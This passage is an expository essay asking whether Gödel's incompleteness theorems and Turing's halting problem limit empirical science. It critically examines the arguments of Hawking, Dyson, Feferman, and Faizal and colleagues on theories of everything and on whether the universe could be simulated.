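# Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit empirical science?

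## The theorems and the two positions

In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel proved in his incompleteness theorems that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can check and that contains basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Alan Turing proved that some problems, including the halting problem, have no general algorithm. Both results appear to concern only mathematics and computation, but physicists, philosophers and theologians have argued for decades about whether they also limit empirical science. Some hold that they don't, because scientists weigh evidence rather than prove things from axioms. Others hold that the limits apply to physics, because physicists use mathematics to derive their predictions.

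### Formal systems and incompleteness

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, in which a machine can check whether something is a proof. The logician Solomon Feferman (2006) explains in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* that one builds such a system by listing the basic symbols, specifying which strings of symbols count as sentences, choosing some sentences as axioms, and setting the rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Logicians say that the system "proves" the last sentence on the list, and that it "refutes" a sentence when it proves the negation.

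The two systems that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA consists of the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction (if 1 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). ZFC consists of the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can write nearly all of current mathematics.

David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, wanted to base all of mathematics on a formal system that was consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. In September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, Gödel announced a result that ruled this out. Hilbert said his famous line "We must know, we will know" in a speech in the same city the next day.

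Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems whose axioms and proofs a machine can check. If such a system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, its language has a statement that the system neither proves nor refutes. Such a statement is called independent of the system's axioms.

The theorem needs each of its conditions. If axioms did not have to be mechanically checkable, one could take all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms and have a complete system, but no machine could check whether a given statement was an axiom. Without consistency the theorem fails trivially, since an inconsistent system proves everything. The system must also contain enough arithmetic. The cosmologist John Barrow, in *Gödel and Physics*, gives examples of complete theories that contain too little: Euclidean geometry, and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.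 But seven simple axioms, a fragment of PA, are enough for the theorem to apply.

The proof depends on turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel gave each symbol a number and coded a string of symbols as a product of prime powers. If three symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 5, the string becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵ = 75,000. Because every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from its code. A proof is a finite list of strings, so it gets a code too. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is then an arithmetical relation between numbers, like "n is divisible by m", though it takes far longer to write out.

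The next step is to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Some formulas contain a variable x that can be replaced by a number. Let F(x) be the formula "the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the formula whose code is x has no proof in S". This formula has its own code, f. Putting f into F gives a sentence G, which is true exactly when the sentence obtained by putting f into the formula whose code is f has no proof in S. The formula whose code is f is F, so that sentence is G itself. G is therefore true exactly when S does not prove G.

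Suppose S did prove G. Then some number would code a proof of G, and S contains enough arithmetic to verify that it does. S would therefore also prove "G has a proof in S", which is equivalent to the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. To show that S does not refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency (it is enough that S proves no false statements of arithmetic). The logician Barkley Rosser later modified G so that consistency suffices.

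The second incompleteness theorem follows from the same argument. "S is consistent" is also a statement about proofs, so one can write it as a sentence of arithmetic. The reasoning in the last paragraph, from the consistency of S to the truth of G, is elementary enough to carry out inside S. If S could prove its own consistency, it could therefore also prove G, but a consistent S cannot prove G. So no consistent system that meets the conditions can prove its own consistency.

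### The halting problem

To prove his result, Turing had to define "algorithm", and he defined it as a procedure that a Turing machine can carry out. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops when run on that input.

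Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then use H to write a program C that takes the text of any program P and runs H to determine what P does when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", C goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", C halts. When C is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

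A yes-or-no problem with infinitely many cases is undecidable when no single algorithm, however slow, answers every case correctly. Any problem with finitely many cases is decidable, because a program can store a table of the answers. A single question is therefore never undecidable in this sense. For example, "Does this particular program halt?" has one correct answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. For many programs people do know, because they can see that the program loops or can run it until it stops. The hard cases are programs that have not stopped yet and show no obvious pattern, because running a program for a finite time cannot establish that it will run forever.

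### From undecidable problems to independent statements

Gödel's conclusion can be derived from Turing's result, which is why most work on undecidability in physics starts from Turing. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), a long review, gives the argument. It starts with an undecidable problem and a formal system that proves nothing false about it. Each case of the problem has a corresponding statement, "the answer in this case is yes". If the system proved or refuted every one of these statements, an algorithm could solve the problem by listing all the system's proofs until it found a proof or a refutation of the statement in question. A machine can produce this list because it can check whether something is a proof. But the problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists, and at least one of the statements must be independent, meaning that the system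 can neither prove nor refute it.

There must be infinitely many exceptions. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could put their answers in a table and use the search for the rest.

One example is a program that goes through all the proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it never stops. In 2016 Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia wrote out an explicit Turing machine with this property that had 7,910 states, and Stefan O'Rear found a smaller one the same year.

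Independence is relative to given axioms. G is independent of S, but adding G to S as an axiom gives a system that proves G in one line. The enlarged system still meets Gödel's conditions, so it has an independent sentence of its own, and adding that sentence leaves yet another. Adding the negation of G to S instead also gives a consistent system, but it proves a false statement about whole numbers, so adding an axiom can settle a question incorrectly.

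The best-known independent statement from ordinary mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes. The logician Rachael Alvir, interviewed in 2026 by Natalie Wolchover for *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, disagrees with the common view that it is a question without an answer. She says that Gödel himself noted that his statements were unsettled only relative to one system, and that, for any given question, the theorems don't rule out an acceptable larger system that settles it.

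*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) applies this to physics and argues that incompleteness does not prevent physicists from axiomatizing individual physical theories, because they can always choose axioms that imply the theorems they want. This is right for any single theorem, but whether it is right for all of them at once depends on which theorems a physicist counts as relevant, since every enlarged system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check leaves some statement undecided.

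Inferring that a statement is independent because no one has managed to prove it is also risky. Feferman recalls some people speculating that Fermat's last theorem had gone unproved for three centuries because it was independent of PA. Andrew Wiles later proved it, with great difficulty.

### Two views of what this means for science

The argument that the theorems do not limit empirical science begins with how scientists come to accept a claim. In an online note, *Gödel's Theorem*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that the theorem is about deduction from axioms, which is far from our only source of knowledge and is not even a common way of reasoning in the sciences. The astrophysicist Geraint Lewis, in The Conversation's *Where's the proof in science?*, even says that science has little to do with proving anything.

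The physicist Mano Singham makes the same distinction in *The logic of science-5* (2011). A pure mathematician can be content that a theorem follows from the chosen axioms, but a scientist wants to know whether a claim is true of the world and must check it against data. Singham's example is the tobacco industry, which long disputed that smoking causes cancer by pointing to smokers who never got it. Epidemiologists still established the link, with evidence that would not amount to a proof in any formal system.

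Gödel's theorem limits what follows from a fixed set of axioms, but scientists can always change theirs. Barrow gives an example from particle physics, where some early attempts at a unified theory of the forces implied that neutrinos have no mass. When experiments showed that they do, physicists extended or changed the theory, without having to ask whether "neutrinos have mass" was provable from the old axioms. Barrow observes that in practice a gap of the kind Gödel found would be hard to tell apart from an inadequate theory.

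But Singham also grants that scientists use the methods of mathematical proof extensively, and the opposing view builds on this. To test a physical theory, scientists have to calculate what it predicts. If nobody can do the calculation, even in principle, there is no prediction to compare with the measurement. Stephen Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, argued that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results have no proof, some physical problems have no prediction.

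This argument is weak as a bare syllogism. Mathematics contains statements that a given system cannot settle, and physics uses mathematics, but it does not follow that physics uses those statements. Barrow points out that describing nature may require only the part of mathematics that has no such gaps.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, try to close this gap by treating a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system that meets Gödel's conditions. They conclude that no purely algorithmic theory of everything (a single finite set of laws meant to cover all fundamental physics) is possible. Their argument depends on the claim that the unprovable sentences correspond to "empirically meaningful facts", such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole, but they assert this claim without deriving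 it. By their own definition, the true sentences in question are truths about the natural numbers, and Gödel's construction produces a sentence like G, which concerns the codes of proofs. A sceptic would want to know why such a sentence should describe a black hole. Evan Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, adds a different objection, that incompleteness limits what people can know about a system but does not change what the system can do.

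The better support for this side comes from worked cases. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that over the past decade researchers have proved a growing number of central problems in physics undecidable. One is whether a material has a spectral gap, an energy difference between its lowest state and the next one. The usual method is to design a physical model whose behaviour follows the steps of a Turing machine, so that a question about the model becomes a question about whether the machine halts. These results are theorems about models that physicists could write down, and they do not rest on an analogy between physics and logic. Someone who thinks science is exempt therefore has to explain why they do not matter.

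Barrow sorts people who accept that the limits carry over to science into optimists and pessimists. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote that Gödel's discovery was a "constant drain on the enthusiasm" with which he did research. Stanley Jaki, a Catholic priest who wrote on physics and theology, argued from the second theorem that no mathematical cosmology can contain the proof of its own consistency, so none can show that the world had to be the way it is. But the physicist Freeman Dyson was delighted, and took incompleteness as a sign that physics will never run out of things to discover.

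Jaki said that his conclusion would stand even if a theory accounted perfectly for every known phenomenon, which is all an empirical scientist could ask of a theory. His argument excludes only a demonstration that the theory is necessary, and physicists don't need one. Barrow also counts Roger Penrose among the pessimists, which is debatable. Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that human thought goes beyond any computer, but Feferman knew of no place where Penrose says that the theorem limits the search for new laws of physics. Gödel himself drew no strong conclusions for physics. In a story that Barrow repeats, the physicist John Wheeler asked Gödel what connection there was between incompleteness and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Gödel threw him out of the office.

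### What it could mean to constrain science

Barrow argues that there is no reason to expect incompleteness to hinder the search for the laws of nature, but that it may well limit what physicists can predict about the outcomes of those laws. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A limit on what scientists can learn from data would be a third kind of limit. Newton's theory of gravity, which everyone agrees is empirical science, helps to distinguish the three.

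If there were a limit on finding the laws, either no finite set of laws would cover the phenomena, or such a set would exist but physicists could not find it. Newton's law of gravity takes one line to write, and Newton did not deduce it as a theorem from something more basic. Logicians choose their axioms and then study what follows, whereas physicists, as Barrow says, have to discover theirs.

A limit on deriving predictions would not stop us from knowing the laws. One can know Newton's law of gravitation perfectly and still not know whether a given star cluster will ever eject one of its stars. Turing machines are the clearest example, because their rules can fit on a page, yet for some machines no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether the machine will halt. In a universe that worked this way, we could know all the laws and still have no general method for answering some questions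 about the future. This obstacle differs from chaos, where a small error in measuring the initial state grows until the forecast is useless, because the halting problem is undecidable even when the initial state is known exactly.

A limit on learning from data would concern the opposite direction, from observations to theories. Early in the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's law predicted. Either the law was wrong or the list of planets was incomplete, and the mismatch alone could not show which. Alexis Bouvard suggested that an unknown planet was responsible, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again looked for an unknown planet. They found none, and Einstein eventually replaced Newton's law.

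Paillusson and Booth (2020), in *Physics and science*, discuss the Uranus case as an instance of underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory. They connect it with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no finite number of observations logically guarantees a general law. They think scientists get past such impasses by adding principles that go beyond the data, such as a preference for simplicity. These ideas are much older than Gödel and Turing and don't depend on their theorems. Paillusson and Booth do see a likeness between asking whether the next step of a computation will be the last and asking whether the next theory will beat the present one. So far this is only an analogy, because Turing's proof relies on building a program that defeats any supposed test of whether programs halt, and they offer no counterpart for theories. To get a theorem about learning,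 someone would have to take a method for drawing conclusions from data and construct a world that defeats it.

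## Whether a physical theory is a system the theorems apply to

Stanley Jaki had argued since the 1960s that Gödel's theorem rules out a theory of everything. Stephen Hawking reached the same conclusion in 2002 and Freeman Dyson in 2004. They give different arguments, which require different answers.

### Three arguments against a theory of everything

Jaki used the second theorem to argue that no theory could show that the world had to be the way it is. Some physicists hoped for something like this. Stöltzner, in *Gödel and the Theory of Everything*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wanted a "logically isolated" final theory, one that would become inconsistent if any constant of nature were changed slightly. Physicists could then calculate the constants instead of measuring them.

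If physicists had such a theory, they would exclude other values of a constant by deriving a contradiction from them, which Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out. To show that the surviving theory is consistent, they would need assumptions that go beyond it, so Jaki is right on this point. But physicists would still have to test the theory after proving it consistent, because many consistent theories are false. Weinberg also allowed that the cosmological constant, which appears in Einstein's equations and affects how the universe expands, might remain unexplained.

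Hawking was thinking of M-theory, the leading candidate for a theory of everything at the time. He considered a set of laws complete if it would let us predict the future to any accuracy, in principle, from the state of the universe at one time. M-theory is a collection of theories that look different but describe the same physics. Each gives reliable calculations only under certain conditions, such as low energy, so none can predict everything. Nobody has found a single formulation that works in all conditions. Hawking suggested that it may be impossible to express the theory in a finite number of statements, and found this "very reminiscent" of Gödel's theorem.

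M-theory's missing formulation only weakly resembles what Gödel proved. He began with axioms that a machine can check and proved that they leave something unsettled, not that some subjects can't be put into axioms. If nobody could write M-theory down in this form, his theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't require a finite number of axioms, since PA has infinitely many (one instance of induction for each property its language can express) and a machine can recognise all of them. Hawking's other arguments, about piles of wood blocks and about physicists being part of the universe they describe, don't depend on M-theory's missing formulation.

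Dyson made his argument in a review of Brian Greene's book *The Fabric of the Cosmos*. He wrote that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules and "include the rules ...", so Gödel's theorem applies to them and physics is inexhaustible. In an earlier book he had only hoped that someone would prove this, and had said he would be disappointed if a finite set of equations described all of physical reality. Of the three arguments, Dyson's comes closest to applying the theorem, because he gives a reason why physics should meet its conditions. The weak step is the last one, from statements the rules cannot settle to the conclusion that physics is inexhaustible.

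### Unsettled arithmetic and settled physics

Feferman replied in a letter to the same magazine two months later. He agreed that if we write the laws of physics in a consistent formal system that includes the axioms of arithmetic, some statements will be independent of it. But those statements are about whole numbers, and the specifically physical laws, he wrote, "could conceivably be complete as such". He also thought that physics needs only fairly weak mathematical axioms. The logician Torkel Franzén, whom Feferman quotes, similarly wrote in a book on the misuse of Gödel's theorem that the theorem doesn't rule out a complete theory of "stars, ghosts and cats", provided that nothing in the theory can be interpreted as a statement about the natural numbers.

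Suppose a toy universe consists of a board with nine squares, each black or white, and its axioms give the colour of every square. These axioms settle every statement about the colours. If we add Peano arithmetic, without any axiom that connects numbers to squares, the combined system meets all of Gödel's conditions. It therefore leaves some arithmetic unsettled, but it still settles everything about the board. The laws of this universe "include the rules for doing mathematics", but its physics is easy to exhaust, so Dyson's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises.

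Real physics doesn't separate numbers from things in this way. Physicists count particles and measure times, so a statement about numbers can turn into a statement about objects. Gödel gave an example in an unpublished paper that Stöltzner quotes. The laws for a single electronic tube, a component of early computers, are simple, but the general laws for any number of connected tubes don't follow from them without mathematics. Gödel pointed out that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) implies a law about a computing machine, namely that it will never find a counterexample if we set it to search for one. If the axioms of mathematics couldn't settle such a conjecture, he wrote, we might need new observations to support the law.

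Gödel's example concerns an ideal machine that never breaks down or runs out of memory, and one can doubt whether a law about such a machine belongs to physics. But if it does, Franzén's proviso fails, because a statement about tubes is also a statement about natural numbers. Feferman's reply therefore refutes Dyson's inference, but it does not show that any realistic physics is complete, and Feferman claimed only that this was conceivable.

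### Does physics meet the conditions?

The theorem applies only to theories whose axioms a machine can check. Barrow raises the possibility that beneath the known laws lie infinitely many others that nobody could list. The theorem wouldn't apply then, but physicists would be worse off than under incompleteness, because they could never write their theory down. The laws we know are few. The Standard Model, which covers every known force except gravity, contains 24 numbers that have to be measured, according to Hawking. A finite list can hold them if each is recorded to finitely many digits.

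The theorem also applies only to theories stated in a precise language. Physicists don't normally write in one, and Weinberg conceded that it would be "foolhardy" to assume that we know even the terms of a final theory, so we have good reason not to be confident about what such a theory will or won't prove. But informality doesn't by itself put a theory outside the theorem's scope. As Feferman points out, mathematicians don't use strict formal languages in practice either, and logicians can still represent their reasoning faithfully in formal systems.

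Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and today's physics, taken as a single system, is probably inconsistent. Hawking notes that it is inconsistent to combine the Standard Model, a quantum theory, with general relativity, a classical one. Physicists manage by using each theory where it works. But nobody would want physics to escape Gödel's theorem by being inconsistent.

The remaining condition is that the system contain enough arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete. In this system we can write two times six as 6 + 6, but we cannot express "x times y equals z" for arbitrary x and y. Barrow reports that arithmetic with multiplication but no addition is also complete. He suggests that the universe might need only one of the two operations, because we could have done every multiplication we have ever done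 by repeated addition. This is true of particular calculations, but physical laws are general. Newton's second law, for example, multiplies mass by acceleration for every mass and every acceleration.

A result by the logician Alfred Tarski is more promising. He showed that the theory of the real numbers (all the numbers on a continuous line) with addition, multiplication and order is complete, and that an algorithm can determine whether any statement in its language is true. Euclidean geometry is also complete, because we can describe its points with real-number coordinates. No formula in the theory's language defines the whole numbers, even though they are real numbers and the theory has both addition and multiplication. A formula with one variable can define only a finite collection of points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. Gödel's coding needs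 whole numbers, so his proof does not work for this theory.

Barrow hopes that theories of physics built on the real numbers might be complete for this reason, and notes that general relativity already describes gravity as geometry. But it takes very little physics to define the whole numbers. An ideal pendulum with a small swing follows a sine wave and passes its resting point at equal intervals forever. If we add the sine function to Tarski's language, we can define a whole number as a time at which the pendulum passes this point, counted in units of the interval. We can then add and multiply whole numbers, so the theorem applies. The same is true of any theory that includes a perfect clock that never stops.

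No real pendulum swings forever, and if the clock stops after a fixed time, this definition gives only finitely many numbers. Barrow similarly argues that if the laws of the universe refer to only finitely many things, the resulting system is complete, however many there are.

However, physicists could have a complete theory and still be unable to get most answers out of it. According to Barrow, deciding whether a geometrical statement with n symbols is true can take up to exp(exp(n)) steps. For ten symbols this is about 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ steps, while only about 10²⁷ nanoseconds have passed since the universe began to expand.

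### Axioms or a family of models

All of this assumes that a physical theory is a set of axioms. Many philosophers of science, including Bas van Fraassen, think it is better understood as a family of models, each representing a way the world could be if the theory were true. Newton's theory of gravity has models with eight planets, with nine and with none, so the statement "There are eight planets" is independent of his laws. Physicists don't consider this a defect, because astronomers can count the planets by observation.

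In this sense, physical theories are incomplete on purpose. Mathematicians, by contrast, wanted PA to describe a single structure, the whole numbers, but Gödel showed that it leaves some truths about that structure unproved. When someone says that a physical theory leaves a fact unsettled, it helps to check whether the fact is like Gödel's sentence G or like the number of planets.

Hilbert tried to axiomatise physics by proposing four axioms for the physics of fields, and claimed that everything physically meaningful about the future follows from the present state of the world. In 1949 Gödel found a solution of Einstein's equations that describes a rotating universe, in which some paths lead back into their own past. Such a universe has no single order of time, and therefore no "present state of the world" to start from. Stöltzner notes that this failure differs in kind from incompleteness.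 Gödel had shown that a concept in the axioms does not fit all of their solutions, whereas an incompleteness result shows that some true statement has no proof.

Stöltzner's own objection is that physics is organised in levels, from a possible theory of everything to atoms and larger things, rather than as one system. Following the physicist Walter Thirring, he argues that the laws of the deeper levels don't completely determine what happens at the others, though nothing there contradicts them. For example, a single atom looks the same from every direction, but it loses this symmetry when it becomes part of a molecule. It makes sense to speak of an electric dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge, only after the symmetry is broken. Physicists often need facts about larger systems to choose among the solutions of the deeper equations. Stöltzner concludes that this structure is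 "very far from being naively gödelized".

This is a fair account of how physicists work now. It is weaker as an argument about what a final theory could do, because supporters of such a theory already admit they might not be able to deduce everything from it in practice.

Thinking in terms of models doesn't remove the problem either. Every statement is true or false within one fully specified model, but a physicist still needs calculations or proofs to find out which statements are true. The limit then applies to working out the consequences of a theory, as Barrow expected.

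### Quantum gravity as a formal system

Faizal and colleagues make a much stronger claim than Hawking or Dyson. They argue that the universe contains facts that no algorithm can reach, and that it therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues imagine a formal system for quantum gravity that has symbols for quantum states, fields and curvature, with spacetime to be derived from the axioms. Nobody has such a theory, but it is reasonable to assume for the sake of argument that it would meet Gödel's conditions. They also require "empirical completeness", meaning that the theory covers all physical phenomena. *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025), their companion essay, warns readers not to confuse this with mathematical completeness. The warning is right, but it causes a problem for their argument, because Gödel's theorem rules out only mathematical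 completeness. A theory could therefore meet all their requirements unless some of the unprovable sentences describe physical phenomena.

To connect the two, they use a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system of the relevant kind, there is a number c such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c. If it could do so for arbitrarily large bounds, we could write a short program that searches the proofs for a string of complexity above, say, a billion and prints the first one it finds. This is a contradiction, because the program would be far shorter than a billion digits, and no program that short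 can print such a string.

*Application of Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity* (Faizal, Shabir and Khan, 2025) states this theorem correctly. But in the paper about simulation, Faizal and colleagues wrongly claim that any sentence whose own complexity is above the limit is independent of the system. A counterexample is the sentence "S = S", where S is a random string of a billion digits written out in full. This sentence is extremely complex, but it can be proved in one line.

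The mistake matters to the argument about black holes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, so the number of its possible microstates (exact microscopic states) grows exponentially with the area. Describing one of them may take an enormous amount of information. In the companion essay, Faizal and colleagues infer that if this information is complex enough, it is unprovable within the theory. Chaitin's theorem shows only that the theory can't prove that the description has no shorter version. It doesn't prevent anyone from writing the description down or deriving what a black hole in that state will do.

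A simpler objection is that a particular black hole's microstate, like the number of planets, is a fact no one expects to derive from the laws of physics alone. If the laws don't imply it, we don't need Gödel's theorems to explain why.

Faizal and colleagues are more cautious in some places in the companion essay than in the paper. They separate the physical axioms from the mathematical ones, such as ZFC, and say it is unclear whether the limits have any physical meaning or follow trivially from including mathematics. This is very close to Feferman's objection. They also grant that "only a vanishingly small fraction" of unprovable statements could plausibly concern specific physical properties, and that showing such a connection requires an explicit construction.

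They then argue that the conclusion holds anyway on either of two views. On one, which they call Universal Actualism, everything that follows mathematically from the final theory is physically real, so they say its "Gödelian consequences" must be real too. But they define this view as the claim that the theory's theorems are physical facts, and G is not one of its theorems.

On their other view, Selective Actualism, only some mathematical results are physically real. They argue that if these include no unprovable sentences, something has to identify and remove all the unprovable ones, which no algorithm can do. But nothing has to do this sorting. In the example of the board, we can tell from the words in a statement whether it is about squares, without a list of the unprovable statements of arithmetic.

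Faizal and colleagues propose a "Meta-Theory of Everything", which adds to the original system a truth predicate, which marks certain sentences as true, and axioms about the predicate that no machine can list. They say that this predicate certifies every Gödel sentence of the original system, but their own conditions rule this out, because they require any sentence marked as true to hold in every model of the original theory. By Gödel's completeness theorem for ordinary logic, the kind they use, any sentence that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. The predicate can therefore mark only sentences that are already provable in the original system, which excludes G. They could instead require truth in one intended model, but then they would have to specify it, and the model they use to define truth is the whole numbers, not the universe.

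They support the idea of "non-algorithmic understanding" with an argument by Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who hold that a human mathematician can see that G is true although the system can't prove it. But as Feferman explains in his account of the second theorem, the system does prove "if this system is consistent, then G". A mathematician who asserts G has added the assumption that the system is consistent, and a programmer could add the same assumption to a machine. Nobody has written the theory of quantum gravity yet, so nobody can see that it is consistent.

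### From "no algorithm decides it" to "no algorithm can run it"

The argument against simulation is that any simulation is an algorithm, no algorithm can compute the truth predicate, and so no simulation could reproduce the whole universe. This would follow if nature contained such a predicate. Without one, the argument rests only on theorems about what no algorithm can decide, and these don't imply that no algorithm can simulate the universe.

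Redden illustrates the difference with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead. The rules are simple enough for a child to apply, but no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. A computer can run the game without the answer, because it only has to work out the next step.

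The same is true of the argument from complexity. Faizal, Shabir and Khan infer from Chaitin's theorem that the universe can't be the computational result of a formal system. But a program of a few lines can print every string of digits in order of length, including all the strings whose complexity the system can't prove. A computer can therefore generate things that a given formal system can't prove everything about.

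The inference would be valid for some imaginable laws. Suppose a lamp flashed in the nth second exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. We can state this law in one sentence, but no program could produce the flashes, since it would have to solve the halting problem. Redden uses the term hypercomputation for physical processes that do what no Turing machine can, and argues that the universe is beyond simulation only if nature contains such processes. No one has found one. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a blog essay updated in January 2026, objects that the truth predicate assumes a device of this kind. It adds that quantum randomness doesn't help, because a simulator needs only to produce outcomes with the right probabilities, not explain why each one occurred.

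Faizal and colleagues claim empirical backing. They say that if an experiment realises a property that no algorithm can determine, it is evidence that the truth predicate operates in nature. But a single experiment deals with a single case, and a problem with only one case is always decidable. Showing that a physical process goes beyond algorithms would require evidence about an unlimited series of cases, like the flashes of the lamp.

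The blog review *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, from Against Professional Philosophy, accepts that incompleteness affects any algorithmic theory of quantum gravity but rejects the proposed remedy, non-algorithmic understanding. It objects that nobody has explained what such understanding is or how it works, so a physicist could invoke it whenever an ordinary theory failed. Physicists could instead accept that their theories are incomplete and keep improving them. This seems the better response even if incompleteness does affect every such theory, which the review accepts too readily.

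Khan (2026), who had written the paper on Chaitin's theorem with Faizal and Shabir, was much more favourable in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*. He asked Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino to make clear that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature and not just to human minds. He also suggested that something like consciousness exists in a Platonic realm, outside spacetime, and generates the physical world. In *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"*, they accept the first point. They write that their claim concerns "reality itself, independent of any human observer", and they extend the argument of Lucas and Penrose "from mind to world".

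This directly contradicts Redden, who holds that incompleteness limits only what we can know. It also makes their claim harder to support, because an argument about what mathematicians can see to be true, even a sound one, would be evidence only about mathematicians. To support a claim about the world, they would need to name a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable problem, and a black hole's microstate is not one.

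## What axioms settle about a single experiment

A physicist tests a theory by calculating what it predicts for one experiment, such as where Mars will be on a given night, and comparing the prediction with a measurement. Even weak axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove every true statement that a given calculation ends with a given result. So if a program can calculate a theory's predictions, the axioms settle each of them, and incompleteness doesn't get in the way of the test.

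### Every finished calculation has a proof

Gödel needed a version of this fact for his own theorem. As Feferman explains, PA proves or refutes every numerical instance of any relation that a program can check with loops that run a preset number of times. Examples are "m divides n" and "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m".

The simplest case is a sum. Let 2 stand for 1 + 1, 3 for 2 + 1 and 4 for 3 + 1, and take the axiom x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Then 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. Another axiom reduces multiplication to addition in the same way.

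A program's run is longer but works the same way. We can write down the machine's complete state after each step: the tape's contents, the machine's position on the tape, and the next rule. Each state follows from the one before by a single rule, and checking this takes only arithmetic with particular numbers. If the program stops, the list of states amounts to a proof that it stops after that many steps with that output. The seven axioms mentioned earlier are enough for this, without induction. They are also enough to disprove every wrong answer. For example, if a program prints 7 and stops, we can prove from them that it doesn't print 8.

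Suppose a program can take a description of an experiment and a requested accuracy, and print the theory's forecast (in quantum theory, a probability) to that accuracy. Each forecast then comes from a calculation that finishes, so the axioms prove that the theory yields it. This reply is stronger than pointing out that scientists don't reason from axioms, because even a physicist who insisted on a formal derivation of every prediction could have one, though it might be far too long to write out.

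The argument requires that such a program exist, which physicists can't assume for every theory, and that the forecast be of limited accuracy. If a program calculates a voltage as 2.000000 and keeps producing zeros, no finite number of digits establishes that the voltage is exactly 2, but no voltmeter could either.

Only statements about infinitely many cases or unlimited time can be independent of the axioms. If a program stops, running it proves that it does, but we need another argument to show that a program never stops. For some programs that never stop, no such argument can be derived from the axioms.

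### Hawking's wood blocks

Hawking used a pile of wood blocks to illustrate his claim that unprovable mathematics leads to unpredictable physics. He asked whether you can always divide an even number of blocks into two piles, neither of which you can arrange in a rectangle. A pile that cannot form a rectangle contains a prime number of blocks, so his question is Goldbach's conjecture.

With 20 blocks, piles of 2 and 18 fail because 18 blocks make a rectangle of 3 by 6. Piles of 3 and 17 work. Any even number N of blocks can be split into two piles in at most N/2 ways, and each pile has only finitely many rectangles to try. The axioms of arithmetic therefore settle the outcome for every particular set of blocks. They may leave unsettled only the general claim that every even number above 2 can be split into two piles that work.

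Hawking conceded this in the same lecture. He called the example incompleteness "of sort" but "not the kind of unpredictability I mean", since a finite number of trials answers the question for any specific number of blocks. The example therefore doesn't support his claim that some physical problems cannot be predicted, at least if a physical problem is something one could physically set up.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and is still open. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies, though it is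 not prime. The weaker version doesn't imply the original conjecture, which Karazoupis (2026) still treated as unproved on 4 December in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Nobody has shown that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA either. A proof that it is independent would also show that it is true. If it were false, some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and PA could prove this by direct calculation. PA would then refute the conjecture, so it would not be independent. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* uses similar reasoning to show how "this machine never stops" can be true but unprovable.

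### A machine that searches for a contradiction
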